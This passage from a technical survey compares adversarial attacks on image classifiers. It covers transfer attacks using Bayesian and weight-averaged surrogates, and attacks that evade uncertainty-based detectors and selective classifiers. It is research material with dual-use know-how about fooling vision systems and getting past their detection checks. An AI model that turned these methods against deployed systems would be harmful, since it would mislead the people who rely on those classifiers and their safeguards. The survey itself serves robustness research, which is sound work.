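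The effect appears smaller in a simpler test. An adversarially trained network kept 47.06% accuracy under PGD, 41.21% under LAFEAT without hidden layers and 41.05% under LAFEAT with them. Hidden layers therefore accounted for 0.16 points of the roughly 6-point drop in accuracy from PGD to full LAFEAT.

The added signal may improve an attack's speed more than its final strength. Yu and colleagues ran LAFEAT and Auto-PGD with the DLR loss for 1,000 steps each on four defences. LAFEAT matched Auto-PGD's final accuracy after 4, 15, 25 and 160 steps, respectively. However, LAFEAT's other changes may have contributed to this speedup, and Auto-PGD with the DLR loss is weaker than a multi-targeted attack.

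### Starting points that spread the outputs

PGD's random start changes the pixels a great deal and the network's output very little. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, choose the starting point by its effect on the output. They draw a random number w(c) between −1 and 1 for each class and take two steps of size ε that increase

Σ_c w(c) z(c).

If w is 0.2, −0.9 and 0.7 for three classes, these steps raise the logits of the first and third classes and lower that of the second. An ordinary attack then starts from the resulting input. Each restart uses a new w, so the runs begin in different parts of the output space.

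On a hardened CIFAR-10 network, the logits of different starting points were 6.41 apart on average, compared with 0.38 for ordinary random noise. Two steps of PGD from random noise raised the distance only to 0.43, because the steps all push in much the same direction.

The main test isolates the effect of the starting point better than any other experiment in this group, because the two attacks differed only in their first two steps. Both used the margin loss, the same total number of steps and 20 restarts.

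| Network | Budget ε | Steps | Random start | Diversified start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 40 | 90.31% | 90.21% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 20 | 46.06% | 44.45% |
| Feature denoising, ImageNet | 4/255 | 50 | 43.5% | 42.3% |

The gain of 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 is about 80 times the variation between repeated trials. But the random direction w ignores the correct label, so it can raise the correct class's score as easily as lower it. Tashiro and colleagues found that the first restart was sometimes worse than an ordinary one, and that the benefit came from using several restarts.

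Loss-only attacks reach almost the same accuracy if they take many more steps. On the CIFAR-10 network, Gowal and colleagues' multi-targeted attack left 44.03% accuracy with 180,000 steps per picture, while a tuned version of the diversified attack left 44.00% with 3,000. The added signal exposed hardly any new errors, but it reduced the computation to a sixtieth. PGD left 44.51% with 180,000 steps, and even the untuned diversified attack did slightly better with 400.

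Ma and colleagues later included the method in a comparison, with 100 steps and five restarts. It was the strongest of four existing untargeted attacks on 8 of 17 networks. On the network trained by adversarial interpolation, it reduced accuracy to 50.85%, compared with 73.05% for PGD. On the TRADES network, it was weaker than the DLR loss, reducing accuracy to 54.83% compared with 53.66%.

### The two halves of the margin

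Ma and colleagues use what they call imbalanced gradients to explain why some networks resist PGD but fail against a slightly different attack. The gradient of the margin loss has two parts, one that raises the rival class's logit and one that lowers the correct class's. If they point in opposite directions, the larger part determines the attack's direction, which may be the wrong one.

A numerical version of their example has one input, x = 0, a budget of 2 and two logits:

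correct class: 2 − 1.5·sin(2x), rival: 1 − x.

At x = 0 the correct class has a logit of 2 and the rival has a logit of 1. Moving right lowers the correct class's logit at a rate of 3 and the rival's at a rate of 1, so the margin loss rises and the attack moves right. It stops at x ≈ 0.62, where the correct class still leads by 0.20, and no point further right within the budget makes that lead smaller. An attack that only maximizes the rival's logit moves left. At x = −2 the rival's logit is 3 and the correct class's is 0.86, so the model misclassifies the input.

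The margin decomposition attack takes advantage of this. For the first 20 of its 100 steps, it follows only one of the margin's two parts, switching parts with each restart. For the other 80, it follows the full margin. Like GAMA, it ends on an ordinary loss, but it needs no information beyond what the margin contains.

More computation alone didn't close the gap between PGD and margin decomposition on the network trained by adversarial interpolation. PGD left 72.48% accuracy with 40 steps and 70.70% with 400 steps from each of 100 starts, while margin decomposition left about 45%. The network also passed the usual checks for gradient masking. For example, an attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeded 100% of the time.

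Ma and colleagues trace much of the imbalance to label smoothing, a training method that assigns a small, equal probability to every wrong class. It discourages the network from telling the wrong classes apart, so their logits have small gradients and the correct class's gradient dominates. When they adversarially trained the same network with and without label smoothing, smoothing seemed to raise its accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%. Under margin decomposition, the accuracy was 44.70% without smoothing and 44.54% with it.

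The attack's advantage depends heavily on which attack it is compared with. In each pair in this table, the first figure is the model's accuracy under the best existing attack of that type, and the second is its accuracy under Ma and colleagues' version.

| Defence | Untargeted | Multi-targeted | Set of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible adversarial training | 46.32 / 39.91 | 35.94 / 34.87 | 34.19 / 33.84 |
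| Bilateral adversarial training | 44.73 / 39.39 | 38.55 / 37.03 | 36.61 / 36.48 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 50.85 / 45.07 | 37.53 / 37.54 | 36.46 / 36.55 |
| TRADES | 53.66 / 52.74 | 52.53 / 52.51 | 52.54 / 52.51 |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32 / 44.70 | 44.52 / 44.49 | 44.45 / 44.45 |

On the network with the largest gain, that gain shrinks from 6.41 points to 1.07 and then to 0.35. The largest gain over AutoAttack across the 17 networks is 0.40 points. Trying each wrong class in turn evidently avoids most of the imbalance, because the attack no longer depends on which wrong class the margin favours.

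Ma and colleagues gave the attacks of each type the same total number of steps, but not the same step sizes. PGD used a fixed step of ε/10, while margin decomposition started with steps of 2ε and gradually shortened them. They found that larger initial steps made margin decomposition clearly stronger, so some of its gain over PGD is due to step size. The same is probably true of Tuna and colleagues' hybrid.

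### One network under all these attacks

Three of these studies use the same TRADES network, so their results can be compared. In each study, the baseline is the strongest attack that lacks the added signal and uses a comparable number of steps.

| Added signal | Budget ε | Baseline | With the signal | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMA's distance term, five restarts | 0.031 | 53.32% (multi-targeted) | 53.17% | 0.15 |
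| GAMA's distance term, five target classes | 0.031 | 53.32% (multi-targeted) | 53.09% | 0.23 |
| Hidden layers (LAFEAT) | 0.031 | 53.08% (AutoAttack) | 52.98% | 0.10 |
| Diversified starts | 8/255 | 53.66% (DLR loss) | 54.83% | −1.17 |
| Margin decomposition, multi-targeted | 8/255 | 52.53% (multi-targeted DLR) | 52.51% | 0.02 |

None of the gains from added signals reaches a quarter of a point. AutoAttack left 53.08% accuracy with a budget of 0.031 and 52.54% with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.0314). Making the budget about 1% larger seems to have lowered accuracy by half a point, more than twice as much as the best added signal did.

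An attacker has little to gain against TRADES, a sound defence, because AutoAttack's estimate is probably already close to the true robust accuracy. Added signals help more on networks whose output gives a misleading gradient, where the choice between two ordinary losses can also change the result by 10 points or more.

### Letting a search choose the loss

Since the best loss differs from one defence to the next, some researchers have automated the choice. Yao and colleagues (2021) observed in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* that experts build attacks on particular defences from a few reusable parts: the loss, the attack's settings and changes to the network. Their program searches combinations of these parts for one that works against a given defence.

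*MOS-Attack* (2025) combines eight losses, four already in wide use and four found by automated searches, and optimizes several perturbed pictures together under all of them. This is a broader version of the multi-targeted attack, since an attack on a picture that fails with one loss may succeed with another.

Simple losses remain in use, however. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) changes whole regions of a picture without access to gradients, and keeps the changes that raise the loss. It uses the plain margin as its loss, a choice made after preliminary tests.

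A search of this kind could also test whether uncertainty helps. If dropout variance were one of the components available to the search, and its 50 passes counted toward the same compute limit, the search would keep the variance only where it helped more than other uses of those passes.

### Which of these effects could uncertainty have?

The attacks above help in three ways. GAMA smooths the loss surface at the start, diversified starts and margin decomposition escape a bad initial direction, and LAFEAT bypasses an output layer that gives poor gradients.

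Uncertainty is most similar to GAMA's distance term. Both measure squared distances between class probabilities, so both gradients weight each class by how far its probability is from a reference point. For the dropout variance, that point is the mean of the passes, and for GAMA it is the clean prediction. But GAMA's term needs only the forward pass that the attack already makes, while the variance needs 50. The distance term gained about 0.2 points over the margin in the one experiment that isolates it, so the variance would have to do considerably better to justify its computation.

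The hybrid attack is badly designed for escaping a wrong direction because it adds the signs of the loss and uncertainty gradients. The uncertainty gradient can therefore cancel a pixel's step but can't reverse it. In the example with two logits, the loss gradient points right and the error lies to the left, so an uncertainty gradient that correctly pointed left would only stop the attack. GAMA adds its two gradients before taking the sign, so with λ at 50 the added term can outweigh the margin and reverse the step.

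An attacker could avoid this problem by following the uncertainty alone for the first two steps and a margin loss for the rest, as Tashiro and colleagues do with their random directions. A 100-step attack would then need 198 gradients, compared with 5,100 for 100 hybrid steps. But the first two steps seem unlikely to reach a useful starting point. On Tuna and colleagues' two digits, the gradients of the uncertainty and the loss had the same sign at most pixels, so these steps would mostly follow the loss anyway. Diversified starts also work because each one is different, whereas the uncertainty gradient changes little between restarts, apart from sampling noise.

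The dropout variance is least suited to attacking a network with a saturated output, because Tuna and colleagues compute it from the final probabilities. In a two-class model with a logit of 10, the slope of the cross-entropy is only 0.000045, and the factor s² in the variance is even smaller, about 0.000000002. The variance could help against such a network only if the attacker computed it from the logits or a hidden layer.

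## Does uncertainty help when the attacker must work from a surrogate model?

The gap between the surrogate and the real target, one of four that might mislead an attacker, arises when the attacker can't compute the gradients of the victim (the network they want to fool) and follows a surrogate's instead. It doesn't arise in a white-box attack. The attacker can compute the surrogate's gradient exactly, but that gradient is wrong for the victim, so Tuna and colleagues' complaint about relying on a flawed model is justified here. Uncertainty over models also has a clear meaning here, because the attacker doesn't know which network the victim is.

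The linear classifier with 101 inputs shows how badly a transferred attack can fail. Suppose the surrogate and the victim both give the useful input a weight of 1, but each has its own random stray weights of +0.1 or −0.1. An FGSM step with ε = 0.1 lowers the surrogate's score from 0.9 to −0.2. On the victim, the change to the useful input lowers the score by 0.1. The other hundred changes have signs unrelated to the victim's weights, so they mostly cancel and typically shift the score by about 0.1 in either direction. The victim's score ends up near 0.8, so its prediction doesn't change.

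### Averaging and disagreement

Now suppose the attacker has two surrogates, whose loss gradients agree on two inputs and conflict on two others:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of surrogate A | 2 | −2 | 3 | −1 |
| Gradient of surrogate B | 2 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the difference | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1 |

Suppose the victim's gradient is also 2 and −2 for the first two inputs, and its entries for the other two are unrelated to either surrogate's. A step of Euclidean length 1 along A's gradient raises the victim's loss by 1.9 on average, because much of that step is along inputs 3 and 4. A step of the same length along the average gradient raises it by 2.8.

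Maximising the surrogates' disagreement does the opposite. If their losses start out equal, the variance between them grows fastest in the direction shown in the last row of the table, where one surrogate's loss rises as the other's falls. A step in that direction doesn't change the two shared inputs and is as likely to lower the victim's loss as to raise it. The attacks described below all average losses or gradients rather than maximising disagreement, so their success is not evidence for Tuna and colleagues' approach of following the dropout variance.

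Averaging works less well with sign steps. If A's third entry were 4, the average would be 0.5, and a sign step would move the third input as far as the first two. The attacker can avoid this by alternating between the surrogates. One step on A and one on B then move the first two inputs by 2α each and return the other two to where they started.

### Sampling the networks that the victim might be

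Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, put the attacker's ignorance into Bayesian terms. They assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture, training set and weight decay, but not its weights, and can't query it. Because training involves chance, the victim is, to the attacker, a random draw from the networks that training could have produced, and the Bayesian posterior approximates this distribution. The best perturbation minimises the correct class's average probability over S sampled sets of weights θₛ:

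minimise (1/S) Σₛ p(y | x + δ, θₛ), within the perturbation budget.

Attacking a single surrogate amounts to replacing the whole distribution with one sample.

The most direct way to get more samples is to train more networks. If the attacker trains them as the victim's owner did, they come from the same distribution as the victim. Gubri and colleagues therefore consider such an ensemble the best possible surrogate for a known architecture, given unlimited computation. Their cheaper alternative, cyclical stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (cSGLD), gets all its samples from one training run:

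1. Train with a high learning rate, so that the weights move a long way.
2. Lower the learning rate, add noise to the updates, and save the weights after each of the last few epochs.
3. Raise the learning rate again and repeat. The ImageNet run has five cycles of 45 epochs and saves three sets of weights in each.
4. Attack with BIM, using a different saved network at each step.

The attack computes one gradient per step, the same as with a single surrogate, so only training requires extra computation. The table shows success rates with a budget of 4/255 and 50 steps. The surrogate and victim have the same architecture, ResNet-50 on ImageNet and PreResNet-110 on CIFAR-10.

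| Surrogate | ImageNet, epochs | ImageNet, success | CIFAR-10, epochs | CIFAR-10, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 130 | 57.79% | 300 | 77.59% |
| Two networks | 260 | 74.25% | 600 | 84.75% |
| Five networks | 650 | 92.81% | 1,500 | 94.81% |
| Fifteen networks | 1,950 | 98.28% | 4,500 | 97.83% |
| cSGLD | 225 | 90.77% | 300 | 92.74% |

These gains are far larger than any from an auxiliary signal in the white-box tests on defended networks. On ImageNet, cSGLD does as well as about 4.3 separately trained networks, which would need 2.5 times as much training computation. An attacker who has the computation to train fifteen separate networks still does better with those than with cSGLD.

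Sampling also helps against other architectures. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and equal training, cSGLD raised the success rate from 23.37% to 61.54% on DenseNet-121 and from 12.59% to 31.11% on EfficientNet-B0. A distribution over ResNet-50 weights doesn't include either victim, so different architectures must share some weaknesses. Ilyas and colleagues argue that they learn the same fragile features, which would explain this. But with MNASNet as both surrogate and victim, cSGLD lowered the success rate from 29.19% to 25.27%.

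Some of the largest gains have little to do with uncertainty about the victim. With a Euclidean budget on CIFAR-10, attacks using cSGLD succeeded on 92.38% of pictures, compared with 43.17% for one ordinary network and 62.08% for fifteen ordinary networks. Gubri and colleagues found that the ordinary networks' gradients had practically vanished on 59% of clean pictures, compared with 3% for the cSGLD samples. The ordinary surrogates were saturated, and an attacker can also fix that by changing the loss. Just adding momentum, which carries part of each step's gradient over to the next, raised the single network's success rate to 72.34%.

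A more accurate approximation of the posterior doesn't guarantee better transfer either. Gubri and colleagues also tried Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most accurate method, on an MNIST network small enough to allow it. With a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean norm, attacks computed on the Monte Carlo samples fooled a target network of the same architecture on 2.66% of images, compared with 44.19% for attacks computed on one ordinarily trained network and 99.17% for cSGLD. About 86% of the gradients from the Monte Carlo samples had vanished, but so had 78% of the ordinary network's, so vanishing gradients can't fully explain the difference. The Monte Carlo samples may also not resemble networks produced by ordinary training, which is how the target was trained.

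### Adding noise to one network's weights

In *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) start with a trained network. At each step of the attack, they add fresh Gaussian noise to every weight and compute the gradient of the resulting network, so each step uses a new surrogate. This basic version needs no further training.

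The attacker can improve the surrogate by fine-tuning it for ten epochs. Each update finds the small change in the weights that raises the training loss fastest, then adjusts the weights so that the loss stays low even after that change. Networks with similar weights therefore also classify well, so adding noise to the weights is less likely to produce a useless surrogate. A final refinement, SWAG, averages the weights saved during fine-tuning and adds more noise to those that varied more.

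The table shows average success rates against victims with other architectures, six on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet. The surrogates are ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, BIM, ε = 4/255 | ImageNet, FGSM, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 43.06% | 27.12% |
| With noise on the weights | 57.36% | 40.16% |
| With noise and fine-tuning | 78.98% | 56.98% |
| With SWAG as well | 83.38% | 62.44% |

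Noise alone adds 13 to 14 points, and fine-tuning adds another 17 to 22. With BIM on ImageNet, the complete method raises the average from 27.69% to 91.33%. Because fine-tuning is very similar to sharpness-aware minimisation, much of the gain might come from a flatter loss rather than from representing uncertainty about the victim model.

The gain also depends on the victim model. On two adversarially trained networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, the complete method raised BIM's success rate by less than two points, to 11.02% and 12.02%. On an adversarially trained EfficientNet, it raised the rate from 9.48% to 67.05%. Sampling weights around an ordinary network probably provides little information about a victim whose training made it rely on different features.

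*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by the same group, adds noise to the picture as well as the weights, partly because victim models may process a picture differently before classifying it. Without fine-tuning, this raised average success on ten ImageNet victim models by 17 points over adding noise to the weights alone. The attack averages the loss over M sampled networks and S noisy pictures, so each step needs M × S gradients. The paper also derives a matching form of fine-tuning and shows that it favours minima that are flat with respect to both the weights and the picture.

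### The case for flatness

An example with one input variable illustrates the flatness explanation. Suppose the surrogate's loss has a peak of height 1, and the victim's loss has the same shape but is shifted by 0.5. An attacker who reaches the surrogate's peak then misses the victim's by 0.5. If the peaks are bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.2, the victim's loss at that point is only 0.04. With a standard deviation of 1, it is 0.88. A perturbation on a broad peak therefore transfers better, even if the attacker knows nothing about how the two models differ.

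Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) proposed this explanation for the success of their method, *LGV* ("large geometric vicinity"). They train a finished network for ten more epochs at a constant high learning rate and save its weights four times per epoch. BIM then uses the 40 saved networks in random order, one per step. Starting from a ResNet-50, they attacked eight ImageNet victims with a budget of 4/255. The table's last column is the average over all eight.

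| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | Inception-v3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 45.3% | 17.5% | 5.3% | 23.1% |
| Original with random noise on the weights | 60.6% | 22.9% | 6.6% | 31.4% |
| One network with the average of the 40 sets of weights | 84.9% | 44.2% | 12.2% | 50.3% |
| The averaged network with random noise | 90.2% | 49.9% | 13.5% | 55.8% |
| All 40 networks | 95.4% | 69.3% | 25.3% | 70.9% |

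The averaged network is a single deterministic surrogate, so attacking it involves no sampling, yet it accounts for 27 of the 48 points that LGV gains on average. Its training loss is also much flatter, with a curvature of 30 in the sharpest direction, compared with 558 for the original network. When Gubri and colleagues moved the weights a distance of 100 in random directions, the averaged network's loss rose by 0.40, while the original's rose to 6.67. The perturbations made with LGV also lay on broader loss peaks in image space.

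This evidence is a correlation, because the extra training changes more than flatness. It also leaves 21 points unexplained. Gubri and colleagues found that individual LGV networks transferred less well, although each had a flatter loss than the original, and concluded that one flat LGV model isn't enough. How the weights are spread around their average also matters, since random noise recovers only about a quarter of the remaining gain. Applying the spread from a different network's LGV run around the average recovered about half of the difference between random noise and full LGV. So the directions in which training moves the weights contain information that helps transfer, and separate training runs partly share that information.

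That fits the Bayesian account, in which these directions describe how the victim might differ from the surrogate. But LGV isn't a good posterior by the usual standard of predicting well. Its 40 networks together classify 70.8% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 76.1% for the original network alone. The two explanations also overlap mathematically, because averaging a loss over nearby weights smooths it. Judging by the LGV results, a little over half of the gain can be had with one model, and the rest requires more than one.

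### Averaging over nearby pictures

Variance tuning improves transfer with a single surrogate and no extra training. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, sample N pictures xⁱ around the current one and compute

V(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇L(xⁱ) − ∇L(x).

V is called the gradient variance, but it is the average gradient near x minus the gradient at x, so it doesn't measure uncertainty over models. At the next step, the attack adds V to the new gradient. If the new gradient is close to the gradient at x, the two nearly cancel, and the attack follows the average gradient near x.

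The earlier model x + 0.01·sin(1000x) shows why this might help. Over a neighbourhood much wider than the ripple, its slope averages about 1, the slope of the target function. Averaging therefore removes the ripple, which would point an attack on another model in the wrong direction if only the surrogate had it.

Wang and He used a budget of 16 brightness levels, ten steps and N = 20. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and momentum in both attacks, variance tuning raised the success rate from 43.6% to 71.7% on Inception-v4, from 35.7% to 60.2% on ResNet-101, and from 6.2% to 17.5% on a network trained to resist transferred attacks. Both attacks succeeded on every picture against the surrogate itself, so variance tuning improved only transfer. It needs 21 gradients per step instead of one.

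### Unequal comparisons

Published gains over a single surrogate depend heavily on the attack used with it. Most of the figures above compare a new method with plain BIM, which is a weak baseline for transfer. In the LGV experiments, randomly resizing and padding the image at each step raised the single network's average success from 23.1% to 47.1% without any extra training. Adding momentum and a method that favours gradients through the network's skip connections raised it to 57.4%, which cut LGV's lead over the single network from 48 points to 13.5. Adding random resizing and momentum to LGV also raised its average success, to 81.6%.

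Ghost networks, the closest of these techniques to Monte Carlo dropout, make many surrogates from one by applying dropout or randomly rescaling its skip connections. Gubri and colleagues tested the rescaling version, which raised the single network's average from 23.1% to 33.6% but lowered the average by about two points when added to LGV. Random changes that take little compute are evidently a poor substitute for the variation that training produces.

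The choice of test pictures also affects success rates. Plain BIM succeeded on 57.79% of pictures in the cSGLD experiments but on only 45.3% in the LGV ones, although both used ResNet-50 surrogates from the same collection, a ResNet-50 victim, the same budget and 50 steps. The LGV tests included only pictures that all eight victims classified correctly. This probably removed many borderline pictures, which are easier to attack. This 12-point difference is as large as some of the gains that papers report, so success rates from different papers aren't directly comparable.

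A more general problem is that the surrogate and victim are usually trained on the same pictures. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) report that 16 of the 18 attacks they list were tested with surrogates and victims whose training data overlapped. To remove this advantage, they collected about two million photographs from online services, trained surrogates on selected classes of these photographs, and used the surrogates to attack networks trained on ImageNet. They conclude that shared training data and knowledge of the victim's classes inflate transfer scores.

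Their perturbations lowered the victims' accuracy by 10.7 to 20.5 points when the surrogates distinguished only two classes, depending on the design of the network that generated the perturbations and the noise they fed into it. Their attack is of a different kind from cSGLD and LGV, so their figures don't show how much those two methods would lose in the same setting, though both seem likely to lose something. Gubri and colleagues assume a known training set, and their posterior depends on it. Like the ensembles that Jain and Bates studied, that posterior leaves out the effect of drawing a different dataset, which matters to an attacker who doesn't have the victim's data.

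### When the attacker can query the victim

Some attackers can send pictures to the victim and see its scores or its predicted label. They can then test directions on the victim itself, but testing directions at random in a space of 150,000 pixel values takes a great many queries. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, use a surrogate to narrow the search:

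1. Compute gradients on a reference model for a set of auxiliary pictures. The model can have a different architecture from the victim's, and the pictures can have different labels.
2. Keep the most important parts of these gradients, to reduce noise.
3. Train an autoencoder on them, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and reconstructs it. These few numbers define a smaller space of directions.
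4. Run an existing query attack, but draw its random directions only from that space.

A classifier with C classes has C scores, and the gradient of any loss computed from them is a weighted sum of the C gradients of those scores. Each gradient step therefore lies in a space of at most C dimensions, which for CIFAR-10 means 10 out of 3,072. But that space changes with the picture and from step to step, so this theoretical argument doesn't prove that one small space works for every attack. The paper's measurements support a related but different claim. When each colour channel of a picture is treated as a matrix, attacks leave most of the matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of its component patterns, almost unchanged.

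As a rough calculation, suppose a picture has 150,528 values and a 1,000-dimensional subspace contains half the length of the victim's gradient. An attacker would need about (150,528/1,000) × 0.5² = 38 times fewer queries to estimate a direction equally well inside that subspace. However, the estimate could never capture more than half the gradient's length, so a badly chosen subspace could make the attack worse. Liu and colleagues report consistent improvements across several query attacks, including when the reference model and auxiliary pictures differ substantially from the victim and its training data.

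Disagreement between models might be more useful here than in an attack without queries. When several reference models agree on a direction, the attacker could follow it without testing it. When they conflict, the attacker could use a query to find out which one matches the victim. Liu and colleagues' method builds its subspace from one reference model, so it doesn't test this idea.

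## What changes when the target uses uncertainty to reject inputs?

The attacks described so far succeed as soon as the model gives a wrong answer. Some systems check how certain the model is and refuse to act on an uncertain answer. They may pass the picture to a person, or raise an alarm because high uncertainty can be a sign of tampering. *AEGIS* (2026), a system for detecting adversarial inputs to vision sensors, lets people review the inputs with the highest uncertainty. To get past this kind of check, an attacker has to make the model give a wrong answer with low uncertainty.

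A selective classifier is a classifier that can abstain. It combines a model f with an uncertainty score u and a threshold τ, and accepts the prediction for x if u(x) ≤ τ. Coverage is the share of inputs it accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. Lowering τ reduces coverage, and also reduces selective risk if wrong predictions tend to have higher uncertainty than correct ones. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) gives the example of a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy is about 95% on all test images and 99.5% on the 80% it is most confident about.

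### A goal with two parts

Against a selective classifier, a perturbation δ within the budget has to satisfy two conditions:

f(x + δ) predicts a class other than y, and u(x + δ) ≤ τ.

In general form, the attacker maximises

L(x + δ, y) − λ · max(0, u(x + δ) − τ),

where λ sets the weight of the second condition. The penalty disappears once the system would accept the prediction. Uncertainty has a minus sign here, whereas Tuna and colleagues' hybrid attack adds it to the loss. The hybrid attack also stops at the first wrong prediction, where uncertainty is often close to its highest, so this kind of check might catch many of its successes.

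Letting a model abstain makes the attack harder but doesn't remove adversarial examples. Suppose a two-class model abstains when it gives its predicted class a probability below 0.8, which corresponds to an entropy above 0.50 nats, and it correctly classifies an input with a logit of 2. To cause an error that the model doesn't reject, the attacker has to lower the logit to −1.39. That is a change of 3.39, compared with 2 if the model couldn't abstain. If the logit falls in proportion to the size of the perturbation, the perturbation has to be about 1.7 times as large.

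The attacker wouldn't need an uncertainty term in this example, because once the input crosses the decision boundary, raising the loss further also lowers the entropy. With three classes, raising the loss may not be enough. Probabilities of 0.01 for the correct class and 0.50 and 0.49 for the others give a loss of 4.6, but the entropy is 0.74, so a system with the same entropy threshold would reject the prediction. Targeting a single wrong class would solve this. If u comes from dropout passes or a separate detector, it can stay high even when the model's ordinary output is confident, so the attacker has to take it into account.

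When the target rejects uncertain inputs, an attack must both cause a misclassification and keep uncertainty low enough for the input to be accepted. This differs from Tuna and colleagues' claim that following uncertainty improves the search for a misclassification. An attacker with a perfect search method would not need the uncertainty estimate to fool a classifier that always answers, but would still need it to get past one that abstains.

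### Detecting attacks by their uncertainty

Feinman and colleagues' detector rejects pictures with high dropout variance. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* recounts that the detector caught 96% of adversarial pictures on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary ones. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack specifically for this detector that got past it 98% of the time but needed notably larger perturbations. The attack moved the average of the dropout passes towards the most likely wrong class. The variance fell as the passes came to agree on that class, even though the attack didn't follow the variance's gradient.

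In *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021) show why larger perturbations help the attacker. They attacked an image with BIM at increasing perturbation budgets. The uncertainty rose to a peak near the budget at which the prediction changed, then fell as the network became confident in the wrong class. The table shows how well dropout variance separated attacked images from clean and randomly noisy ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The DeepFool attack estimates where the nearest decision boundary is and stops once it has crossed it.

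| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.12 | MNIST, ε = 0.30 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.02 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| BIM | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| PGD | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| DeepFool | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

On MNIST, a larger budget makes BIM and PGD much harder to detect, even though they follow only the loss. This doesn't happen on CIFAR-10, perhaps because a budget of 0.04 isn't enough to take most images past the peak.

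Tuna and colleagues added a second network to catch the confident errors. It reads the classifier's last hidden layer and was trained to recover the original class from clean, noisy and BIM-perturbed images, so disagreement with the classifier is a warning sign. Combining this signal with four uncertainty measures raised the detection score for BIM on MNIST at ε = 0.30 to 0.99. But the tests used standard attacks with a software library's default settings. None of these attacks accounts for the detector, so the scores don't show how well it would work against someone trying to evade it.

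### Damaging the ranking without changing an answer

An attacker can also make a selective classifier useless without changing its predictions. Galil and El-Yaniv lower the model's confidence in its correct predictions and raise it in the wrong ones, using one gradient-sign step that they shrink whenever it would change the predicted class. Accuracy stays the same, so monitoring accuracy alone won't reveal the attack.

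The measure of damage is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. If the confidence scores were random, this average would equal the model's ordinary error rate. The next table gives the average selective risk and the error rate for five ImageNet networks, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker had no access to the networks' gradients and used ten ResNet-50 networks as surrogates.

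| Network | Error rate | Average risk, no attack | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.0% | 7.0% | 43.7% | 45.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 22.3% | 6.9% | 18.5% | 30.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 28.2% | 9.0% | 23.7% | 31.8% |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 6.7% | 21.0% | 36.0% |
| VGG-16 | 26.5% | 8.1% | 20.8% | 29.8% |

At the larger budget, every network's confidence is worse than random scores at separating correct predictions from wrong ones. For ResNet-50, which has the same architecture as the surrogates, a change of 0.005 (little more than one brightness level) is enough to cause this. When the attacker has access to EfficientNet's gradients, nearly all of that network's 20% most confident predictions are wrong at the same small budget. EfficientNet misclassifies only 22.3% of pictures in total, so this is almost the worst ranking possible.

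The attack's one demanding requirement is that the attacker must know which predictions are correct, or have another model whose predictions are a good substitute for the true labels.

Even when uncertainty is the attacker's whole objective, its own gradient may not be the best one to follow. Galil and El-Yaniv tested this on networks that use the entropy of several dropout passes as their uncertainty score. Following that entropy did slightly more damage at very small budgets, but at larger ones it was much better to follow the probability of the predicted class in a single pass without dropout. They found the same with SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output, trained to decide which predictions to accept. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.005, the attack raised the error rate among accepted predictions as follows:

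| Network inside SelectiveNet | No attack | Following the acceptance output | Following the class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.12% | 7.47% | 7.96% |
| VGG-16 | 0.67% | 7.72% | 8.29% |

Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that the class probability gives the attacker more direct control over the distance to the decision boundary.

### Making every estimate too low

An attacker who doesn't know the correct labels can lower the model's uncertainty on every input. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Emanuele Ledda and colleagues (2023) call this an overconfidence attack. The opposite, an underconfidence attack, would make a system reject good predictions and overload the people who review them. Ledda and colleagues tested only overconfidence attacks.

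One experiment compared two ways of lowering uncertainty on CIFAR-10, using ResNet classifiers with dropout and ensembles of five networks. One attack directly minimises the variance of the predictions. The other, called the stabilising attack, raises the average probability of the class the model already predicts. Both used PGD with 150 steps, 30 dropout passes per step and budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and neither reduced accuracy. The stabilising attack lowered both entropy and variance more than the direct attack.

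This is probably because the variance of the probabilities falls toward zero as a model becomes confident. A cross-entropy loss aimed at the predicted class therefore reduces the variance efficiently without computing its gradient.

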